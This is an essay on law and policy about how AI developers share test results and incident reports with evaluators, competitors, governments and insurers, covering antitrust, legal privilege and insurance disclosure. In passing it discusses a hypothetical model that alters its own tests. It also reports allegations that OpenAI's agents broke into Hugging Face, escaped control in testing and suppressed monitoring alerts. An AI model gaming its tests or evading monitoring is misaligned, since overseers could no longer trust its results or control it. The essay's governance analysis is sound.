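| a planned release date | postpone its own release | high |
| future prices or running costs | keep its own prices up | high |
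| computing capacity for the next quarter | estimate how many customers the other company can serve | high |
| capability scores of an unreleased model | estimate how far behind it is and how soon the model will launch | medium |
| a model's habit of altering its tests | look for the same fault in its own model | low |
| a phrase that defeats a safeguard | block the phrase | low |

Evaluators therefore need to handle some test results carefully. A rival that learns an unreleased model failed a safety test may infer that the launch will be delayed. The computing figures and forecasts that METR saw at Anthropic would also be sensitive if a competitor obtained them. An evaluator should consider what a rival could infer from a fact, whether or not the fact concerns safety.

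### Telling an evaluator, telling a rival and agreeing with a rival

A developer that shares confidential information with its evaluator isn't sharing it with a competitor, because the evaluator provides a service to the developer and doesn't sell frontier models. This holds even if the evaluator has ten competing clients, provided it keeps each client's information from the others. Antitrust law is therefore no reason to refuse an evaluator access, unless the evaluator belongs to a competitor or reports to one.

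An evaluator that passes information between rival developers can create antitrust risk for itself and for them. In the United States, a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement, for example by showing that the developers knew the evaluator was passing their plans to each other and went along with it. A careless remark by an evaluator wouldn't normally be enough, although it could breach a confidentiality agreement or reveal a trade secret.

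The EU Court of Justice considered a similar go-between in *VM Remonts* (2016), where a contractor had used one company's bid to prepare the bids of two rivals. The court held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's conduct if the company directed the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. A developer whose evaluator breaks the rules without its knowledge therefore has a good defence. The evaluator may still be liable, because in *AC-Treuhand* (2015) the same court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run a cartel, even though it sold nothing in the cartel's markets.

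Rivals run the greatest antitrust risk when they agree to act together, even if they exchange no confidential information. If three developers read an evaluator's report and separately decide to delay a release, they have made no agreement, but if they promise each other to delay, a court may see an agreement to restrict output. The same concern would arise if developers agreed not to hire a particular evaluator or agreed on the most they would pay one.

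Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September complaint accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers. Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives company lawyers a concrete case to worry about. But it concerns a joint slowdown, so it doesn't justify a developer withholding an incident report from METR.

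### Agri Stats

The hardest American example for evaluators is Agri Stats, an Indiana data and consulting company that acted as an intermediary in the meat industry. It took figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardised them, and returned detailed comparisons to the processors in reports and meetings. According to the Justice Department, Agri Stats and the processors refused to give the information to restaurants, grocery stores and other meat buyers.

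The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats in 2023. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), they alleged that the company collected some data as often as weekly, only "loosely anonymized" it, and encouraged processors to raise prices and cut output. They also said that processors had rarely, if ever, used the reports to lower prices and win customers. Agri Stats replied that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking, which helps companies become more efficient. The judge declined to end the case before trial.

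The parties settled in May 2026, days before the trial. The proposed terms, which needed the court's approval after a period of public comment, included:

- an end to the sales reports and to other non-public price information;
- no disclosure of which processors, or how many, supplied the figures, and no ranking of individual processors;
- many industry-wide figures in no more detail than quartiles, the four equal groups into which statisticians divide a ranked list;
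- data at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if it reflects decisions about how much to produce;
- reports on similar terms for any interested buyer, including the processors' customers;
- a monitor to check compliance.

Agri Stats could continue to report costs and output within these limits. Its president said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and cut costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

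Because the case settled, no court decided whether the reports were illegal. The government still treats information exchange as a possible violation in its own right. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in March the Justice Department filed a statement in a private lawsuit that accuses turkey producers of conspiring to exchange sensitive information through Agri Stats. The department took no position on who should win.

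Like Agri Stats, an evaluator collects confidential data from most of the leading companies in a concentrated industry, puts the data in a common form and compares the companies. If it also sent each developer a private ranking of everyone's computing budgets and planned releases, the resemblance would be close enough to raise antitrust concerns. METR's four-company pilot differed in that its joint report was public.

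Publishing findings reduces antitrust risk because customers get the information too. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief called it a red flag when companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. The department also left a subsidiary's price reports largely alone because they were less detailed and available to all. Trade-secret law encourages a developer to limit the number of readers, but antitrust risk is greatest when those readers are a few competitors. An evaluator can satisfy both laws by keeping each client's secrets confidential and publishing only findings that anyone may see.

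### Guidance that the agencies withdrew

In the 1990s, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued policy statements for health care that described when exchanging information was likely to be safe. They included a "safety zone" for surveys, which other industries also relied on. A third party had to run the survey and use data more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each figure, none could account for more than a quarter of it, and readers had to be unable to tell who had supplied what. Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023.

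In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they did so because the guidelines no longer offered reliable guidance for modern markets. The agencies had warned in the guidelines that sharing current or future plans on price, output and strategy was riskier than sharing historical or aggregated data. That reasoning still holds because it comes from court decisions and economics, but companies can no longer point to an official document that adopts it.

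Nothing has replaced either document as of early December 2026. In February the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover, listing information and data sharing as a possible subject. The Agri Stats terms partly suggest what enforcers will accept, but they bind only one company. Europe does have guidance, in the information exchange chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

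### What competing developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main arrangement for sharing safety information between developers. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information members may share: flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

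Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. The Forum says it built the system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and the list contains no prices, capacity or release dates. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe them in enough detail for an outsider to judge. The arrangement is a poor substitute for an evaluator because developers decide what to send and only other developers receive it. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

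In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models made few factual errors in one test partly because they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the companies have also come close to a deal on stress-testing.

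The 2025 exercise carried little antitrust risk because the models were already on sale and the public could read the findings. Testing each other's unreleased models would be harder to defend, since each company would learn what the other was about to sell. An independent evaluator could run the same tests without either company seeing the other's model. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to use outside evaluators more, at least for testing before release.

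### Does antitrust law really deter sharing?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI developers from sharing security information. Its main example is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American developers say Chinese laboratories do this on an industrial scale through deceptive accounts. Companies could detect these campaigns more easily if they compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions. But Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

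Even small uncertainties about antitrust law can stop this kind of cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model may want to call someone there that afternoon. If her company's lawyers need two weeks to approve the call, she may not bother to ask. The same thing happened in cybersecurity. In 2014, the antitrust agencies acknowledged that lawyers' warnings were making companies hesitate to share threat information with competitors.

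There are reasons to discount this evidence. Most of it comes from developers, their industry body and people who want the law changed, and the Just Security article recommends a bill that its writers helped to shape. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies from cooperating. The Forum's agreement and the cross-tests came after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, so the lack of guidance did not prevent careful sharing of safety information. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

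Officials have been harsher. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking an exemption that would let them agree to limit development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse".

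These critics mostly object to the idea of a joint slowdown. Companies have good reason to fear antitrust liability for one, and there is also good reason to suspect their motives. Sharing technical threat data is much less risky, though uncertainty probably does delay it. The antitrust objection to a developer's dealings with its own evaluator has almost no merit, and a developer that raises it should have to name the rival that would learn something and explain how.

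### Aggregated data and separate teams

An evaluator can lower the risk by combining figures so that no reader can trace them to a company. This works less well in frontier AI than in the chicken industry because there are fewer companies. If an evaluator has four clients, each quartile contains one company, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which one. The old safety zone required at least five contributors, so METR's pilot would not have qualified. Requiring data to reach a minimum age before it is shared is also a problem, because a warning about a new way past safeguards may be useless after 90 days.

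The information that most urgently needs to be shared seldom raises antitrust concerns. An evaluator could tell all its clients at once that models are learning to alter their tests under a certain type of scoring, without revealing whose model did so or when it will go on sale. It could withhold figures on computing capacity or combine them with older ones.

An evaluator that serves competing developers can use separate teams to help keep one developer's confidential information from its rivals. Staff who see one developer's release plans would not work on a rival's models. A colleague who sees both developers' information would write the comparison, and a lawyer would check it before any client reads it. The developer receiving the evaluator's warnings can send them to its safety staff and keep them from those who set prices and launch dates. This separation costs money and slows comparisons,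 which is a burden for a small nonprofit, but it doesn't reduce what the evaluator may see.

### Review letters

A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can give an advisory opinion. Neither prevents private lawsuits. Just Security also objects that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat.

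That objection is weaker for evaluators. An evaluator's rules for handling several clients' information will be much the same from one assessment to the next, so it could submit them once, wait for the answer and write the rules into its contracts. The European Commission can also give informal guidance on new questions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about competitors that agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance or review letters. One argued that the antitrust agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that Supreme Court precedent arguably forbids it. In that 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused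 to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. A review letter for an evaluator could avoid this difficulty, because the evaluator would be asking to share warnings, not to restrain anyone's releases.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has written an antitrust exemption for a related problem, the sharing of cyber-threat information. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this information. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the agencies considered properly structured exchanges of technical threat data unlikely to raise concerns. Companies still feared private lawsuits, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later.

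The act lets companies monitor their own systems for threats and share technical details of attacks and defences with each other and the government. It protects them from liability if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Companies that give such information to the federal government keep their trade-secret protection and legal privileges, and the public can't obtain it under freedom-of-information law. Under the antitrust clause, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging this information, or helping each other against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. The clause does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

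As of 5 December 2026, the act is in force, but it expires on 11 December. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days in early 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap has kept it in force since the autumn. Industry groups want it extended to 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the deadlock. Companies must keep checking whether the exemption has expired, so it gives them little of the certainty it was meant to create.

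Even when in force, the act would cover only some of what evaluators find, such as a stolen password or an attack on a developer's servers, but not a model's tendency to cheat on tests.

A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. It would exempt from antitrust law good-faith exchanges of information about six kinds of AI risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, and models that escape human oversight. The exemption isn't limited to developers, so it could protect an evaluator that passes warnings between clients. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes, and recipients would need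 internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

The bill's exemption, like the 2015 act's, does not cover exchanges of prices and costs, but the bill omits the older act's exclusion of future competitive plans. The omission makes sense for joint delays, which companies could hardly arrange without discussing release dates. Letting only companies that have given notice of a delay discuss dates would be safer, since a warning about a dangerous capability rarely needs to include a date. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress has yet to enact one. An American exemption would also offer no protection under Article 101, and most of these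 developers sell in Europe too.

### The sample file

Antitrust law does not stop a developer from letting its own evaluator or a government tester run an unreleased model's weights. The competitively sensitive facts are how capable the model is and when it will go on sale. An evaluator that also works for a rival should keep both confidential until the model is released.

The training method, item (b), is mainly a trade-secret problem. A general warning that this type of scoring rule leads models to cheat would help every developer and do no obvious harm to competition. But if rivals used the evaluator to exchange their whole research plans, they might stop competing to innovate, and a court could scrutinize that.

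The reasoning transcripts, item (c), reveal little about prices or output once the customer's name and data are removed. The name matters here because a rival would learn from it which company was looking to buy a coding model.

Some details in the incident report, item (d), should be removed before it goes to competitors. Other developers could quickly receive the description of the cheating and the fix, but they should not be told that the repair had delayed the launch from March to June. An insurer that covers several developers could use all their reports to set premiums, as long as it did not show one client another's launch plans. If the developers agreed that none would release a coding model until all had fixed the fault, they would need legal advice about that agreement, however they had learned of the fault.

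## Lawsuits, legal privilege and disclosure to insurers

If someone sues a developer, a court can order the developer and its evaluator to produce what they have shared with each other, even if a confidentiality agreement covers it. This risk is a better reason for caution than antitrust law, but it applies to fewer documents than one might expect.

### How an opponent gets a document

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. Under the federal rules, a party may ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless a privilege covers it. It may also send a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, to people and organisations outside the lawsuit. An evaluator can therefore receive a subpoena for a developer's incident report even if nobody is suing the evaluator.

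An opponent in a lawsuit usually doesn't need to get an incident report from the evaluator. If the report is an ordinary business record, the developer has to produce its own copy, whether or not it ever shared the report. Sharing makes a large difference only when legal privilege would have let the developer refuse. A developer that cites litigation as its reason for withholding a document from an evaluator should therefore be able to name the privilege it would lose.

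Producing a document in discovery doesn't make it public. Courts often issue protective orders that limit who may read the material and how they may use it, although documents used as evidence at trial usually become public.

### Lawyer-client privilege and work product

Lawyer-client privilege, one of the two protections that make up legal privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover a lawyer's business advice or the underlying facts. An engineer who tells the company's lawyer that a model altered its tests can still be asked in court whether the model did so.

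Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged communication to an outsider generally loses the privilege, because someone willing to tell outsiders would probably have told the lawyer even without it.

The other protection, called work product, covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The Supreme Court created it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), which concerned a lawyer's notes of witness interviews. Its purpose is to stop one side from using the other's preparation. Showing a memorandum to a neutral outsider doesn't defeat that purpose, so the protection usually survives unless the recipient is an opponent or is likely to pass the material to one.

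| | Lawyer-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | confidential communications for legal advice | material prepared because of expected litigation |
| Can an opponent overcome it by showing need? | generally no | yes for facts, if it can't get the equivalent without undue hardship; almost never for lawyers' opinions |
| Does showing it to a neutral evaluator end it? | generally yes | usually no, if the evaluator has a firm duty of secrecy |
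| Does showing it to a likely opponent end it? | yes | yes |

### Sharing with an auditor

Dow Chemical was in a tax dispute with the US Internal Revenue Service over two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, said it could not give Dow's accounts a clean opinion without seeing Dow's analysis of the tax question. Dow gave Deloitte a memorandum by an accountant and an in-house lawyer, and later a tax opinion by its outside lawyers. The government then subpoenaed Deloitte and argued that Dow had given up work-product protection by showing the documents to its auditor.

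A federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (2010). Sentelle explained that an auditor isn't an adversary for this purpose just because it might later have a dispute with its client. The test was whether Deloitte could be Dow's opponent in the kind of lawsuit the documents were about, and Deloitte had no part in a tax dispute.

The court also asked whether Deloitte was likely to pass the documents to Dow's opponents. Dow had good reason to expect Deloitte to keep them confidential, because the accounting profession's code forbade revealing confidential client information without consent. The code made an exception for valid subpoenas, but Deloitte could refuse to comply and leave Dow to defend the documents in court, as it did.

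The decision helps AI developers, but AI evaluators have no comparable professional code, so the duty of secrecy has to come from the contract. Sentelle gave two examples of promises that earlier courts had found too weak: a promise to keep material confidential "to the extent possible", and a promise only to give notice before releasing it. A developer should therefore ask for a firm duty of secrecy and a promise to resist any subpoena until the developer has had time to object. The evaluator can still publish its conclusions, since the court accepted that an auditor can give a public opinion without revealing everything it has read.

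Lawyer-client privilege doesn't survive disclosure in the same way. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that showing documents to a company's accountants waives it. A legal memorandum written for a lawsuit may have both protections, and showing it to an evaluator would then end only the lawyer-client privilege. Anthropic's October terms let it redact privileged material from METR's reports, but redaction can't preserve the privilege if METR has already read the advice. A supervised reading room leaves the evaluator with no copy to produce, but the evaluator has still seen the advice and could have to testify about it.

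An evaluator's notes, drafts and unredacted reports would also have little protection of their own in a lawsuit, judging by how courts have treated auditors. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a work-product privilege for accountants. The documents in the *Deloitte* case included an auditor's draft memorandum about a meeting with Dow's lawyers. The appeals court sent the memorandum back to the trial judge to separate the lawyers' thinking, which Dow could protect, from the rest. Someone who sues could therefore still obtain a passage that a developer removed from the public version of a report as commercially sensitive.

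### Sharing with a government

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost work-product protection for expense reports by giving them to an audit agency within the Defense Department. Sentelle distinguished that case from Dow's because the department was the most likely opponent in any dispute about MIT's expenses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation only does testing, but it belongs to a federal government that could sue a developer. A developer therefore has reason to keep its lawyers' assessment of an incident out of the material it gives the Center.

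For lawyer-client privilege, it doesn't matter whether the government is a likely opponent. The leading case in California's federal courts arose from a long dispute over Superman royalties. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was managing the claims of the creators' heirs against D.C. Comics. A lawyer who had briefly worked for him took copies of the files and sent them to D.C. Comics, and Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they issued a grand jury subpoena for the documents and promised in a letter not to pass them to private parties "except as may be required by law or court order". Toberoff handed them all over unredacted. D.C. Comics, which was by then suing him, demanded the same documents.

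Toberoff asked the Ninth Circuit to adopt selective waiver, a rule under which showing a privileged document to one party does not end the privilege against others. The court refused in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012). Judge O'Scannlain wrote that privilege exists to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, whereas selective waiver would encourage them to cooperate with the government. The prosecutors' written promise of confidentiality did not change the result, because it came after the legal advice and so could not have made anyone more candid when asking for it.

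One federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had accepted selective waiver in 1978 because it worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own conduct. Nine others had since rejected the idea. O'Scannlain wrote that the Eighth Circuit's worry had proved unjustified, since companies kept hiring such lawyers and cooperating with the government anyway. He left any change to Congress, which had declined to adopt selective waiver in general.

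Congress has made narrow exceptions. One preserves the privilege when a bank gives documents to its supervisor, and another is in the 2015 cybersecurity act. Neither covers ordinary safety testing of AI models. A developer that voluntarily shares its lawyers' advice with a government tester should expect a later plaintiff to obtain it, at least in most federal courts. State courts apply their own privilege rules, so these federal decisions are only a guide there.

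### A report that never had protection

In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen customer data. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm in September. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and Capital One argued that it was work product and therefore protected from disclosure.

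In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to produce Mandiant's report on the breach. Everyone agreed that litigation was likely when Mandiant began its work. But to withhold the report, the bank also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and it couldn't. Capital One had already contracted with Mandiant to investigate such incidents in January 2019, months before it discovered the breach. The agreement it signed afterward had the same services and payment terms, except mainly that Mandiant now reported to the lawyers. The bank first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, and later reclassified further payments as legal costs.

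Capital One had also sent the report to about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its accountant. The court treated this wide distribution as evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons, not as a waiver. By the same reasoning, sharing an incident report with an auditor makes the report look more like a routine business record, which weakens a developer's claim to work-product protection. But a developer that investigates every serious incident as part of its published safety framework probably has no such protection for its factual reports anyway, so it loses little by showing them to an overseer.

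Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to drop their usual investigators or hire unfamiliar ones after an incident. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia answered that companies could use separate teams, contracts or scopes of work. In an earlier case about a data breach at the retailer Target, a court protected the lawyers' investigation when the company ran a separate investigation into how the breach happened.

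An AI developer could do the same. Its engineers would write a report for overseers on what happened, why, and what they changed. Its lawyers would separately assess who might sue and whether they would win, and outsiders wouldn't need that assessment. This arrangement removes most of the conflict between privilege and oversight if the engineers' report is complete. The court called the report by Capital One's own security team "relatively short and somewhat conclusory". A developer could similarly put its best evidence in the lawyers' version and give an auditor a thin summary. But sending a fact to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, so the auditor could still ask the engineers about it.

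### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

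The state says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the attorney general also cited OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report on the growing difficulty of supervising more capable models.

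A cautious lawyer could conclude that anything OpenAI disclosed became material for its opponent. But withholding information didn't keep OpenAI out of court, and the state also complains about what the company withheld. The attorney general's office had served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, the state says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which it calls stonewalling.

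In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Smalley quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company adds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, so the suit can't show how much sharing information with evaluators will hurt or help a developer, but it does show that the risk of litigation is real. Smalley also reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and that several private plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

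### Is this risk a cost of accountability?

People who have been harmed often can't prove their case without the defendant's records. To them, a developer that fears discovery is afraid of having to answer for its conduct. The law largely supports this view, and courts interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court. If every document shown to an evaluator such as METR became immune from discovery, a developer could protect an embarrassing file by sending it to one.

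Developers can reply that people stop writing things down when they expect an opponent to read them. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for lawyers in *Hickman*, warning that without protection much of what lawyers put in writing "would remain unwritten". The same could happen among engineers. An engineer who would have written "we saw this in March and should have stopped the run" may only say it aloud, and an evaluator who arrives later will not learn of it.

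The reply is more convincing for candid opinions than for logs, because a company can't train or repair a model without recording what happened, and it must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. *Hickman* also protected lawyers' preparation for trial, which is very different from an engineer's routine report. Experience with selective waiver suggests that companies share more than their threats imply. O'Scannlain drew that conclusion from companies' continued cooperation, but did not measure what they had left out of their files.

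A narrow statute could preserve existing privileges when a developer shows documents to an approved overseer. Plaintiffs would lose nothing they could have obtained before, since they would still get the facts and all the unprivileged records. Protecting the records themselves would hurt injured people's cases much more, and would need stronger evidence that staff are now leaving things that matter for safety out of those records.

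### What an insurer needs to know

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and at what price, which requires estimating how often claims will arise and how large they will be. To do this, the underwriter needs a developer's record of incidents and safeguards, and evidence of whether past fixes worked. The underwriter also needs to know how many customers use the same model, because one fault could injure thousands of them at once.

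California's Insurance Code requires insurance applicants and insurers to disclose to each other, in good faith, the material facts that one knows and the other can't find out for itself. A fact is material if it would reasonably influence whether the insurer offers cover or what it charges. If an applicant conceals a material fact, even unintentionally, the insurer may rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the beginning. An AI developer whose policy was rescinded would get its premium back but have to pay any claim itself. Many other states are more lenient when the insurer never asked about the fact, unless the applicant meant to deceive.

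Britain's Insurance Act 2015 has a more graduated rule for business policies. If an applicant deliberately or recklessly withholds a material fact, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. If the applicant withheld it innocently or carelessly, and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion. For example, if a developer paid £1 million for cover that would have cost £4 million with full disclosure, the insurer would owe only a quarter of a £40 million claim, or £10 million.

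A developer that hides an incident from its insurer therefore risks losing its cover. It can avoid this without handing over its lawyers' advice, because the California code requires applicants to disclose only facts about a risk, not their own judgment of it. Withholding that advice is also wise, because an insurer that later refuses a claim becomes the developer's opponent in a dispute over the same incident. Once an insurer is defending the developer against someone else's claim, the two may be able to share legal analysis safely as part of an agreed joint strategy.

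### Pricing without information

Suppose two developers each apply for $100 million of cover. The careful one has a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and the careless one has a 5% chance. The insurer adds 20% to the expected loss for its expenses and profit.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $5 million |
| Premium if the insurer can tell them apart | $1.2 million | $6 million |
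| Premium if it can't | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |

If neither developer shows its records, the insurer can only charge both the average price of $3.6 million. The careful developer knows its expected loss is $1 million and would pay at most $2 million to be rid of the risk, so it goes uninsured and gets no reward for its care. The insurer is left with the careless developer, whose losses $3.6 million doesn't cover, so it raises the price to $6 million. Economists call this adverse selection.

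Now suppose the careful developer can prove its record through an outside review costing $200,000. It pays $1.4 million in all, which is $600,000 less than the most it would have paid. But if there is a 1% chance that the shared records will cost it an extra $60 million in court, beyond what the policy pays, the expected cost is $600,000, which cancels the saving. Even a small legal risk can keep a safe company from sharing its records, and the insurer then can't tell it apart from a company with something to hide.

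One crude way for insurers to separate careful developers from careless ones is to offer a lower premium to those that agree to pay a large part of any loss themselves, which should appeal more to careful developers. But that share has to be large enough to deter careless developers, so careful ones keep much of the risk they wanted to insure. An auditor's verified findings would work better, since the insurer wouldn't need the confidential records behind them. In banking, however, supervisors forbid banks to share their supervisory ratings with insurers.

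### Exclusions in 2026

Insurers seldom publish the questions they ask frontier developers. Their policy wording is easier to find, because American insurers file it with state regulators. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so cover depended on how older terms applied. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, while a policy for technology companies' professional errors might pay for faulty software. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving away from this ambiguity, sometimes by explicitly covering AI but more often by excluding it.

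In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, released exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions are for commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover harm to other people. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that exclusions for products and completed work matter most to companies whose AI may cause harm after they sell it.

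The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents. Almost everything a frontier developer sells would fall within this definition. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it labels "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

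The standard forms are optional, but many insurers seem likely to use them. A lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal in July that a growing number of insurers were filing to use them and "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from discussing exclusions to adopting them. Specialist cyber or technology policies may still cover some losses, so a developer whose general policy contains an exclusion isn't necessarily uninsured.

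Developers' secrecy only partly explains why insurers exclude AI losses. AI claims are new, so insurers have few past losses to study, and a single widely used model could produce many claims in the same week. Full access to every incident report wouldn't remove either problem. But a standard exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, as the average premium did in the example. It also gives insurers no reason to inspect companies, since they won't pay for AI losses anyway. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. That would create demand for policies whose price depends on evidence, although insurers would still need a trustworthy way to obtain it.

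### The sample file

The weights, item (a), are not privileged, because nobody created them to obtain legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. An opposing party in a lawsuit could ask a court for access if it had a good reason, whether or not an evaluator had already tested the model, and any access would probably be tightly restricted. An insurer does not need the weights.

The training method, item (b), is also a business record. If the customer sues over the altered tests, the developer may have to explain the scoring rule, but the court can limit who learns the details. The method isn't privileged, so showing it to an auditor beforehand wouldn't weaken the developer's position on privilege.

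The model produced the reasoning transcripts, item (c), and they record no conversation with a lawyer. The developer would have to preserve them once it expected the customer to sue. An insurer would find a count of how often the model altered tests more useful than the transcripts.

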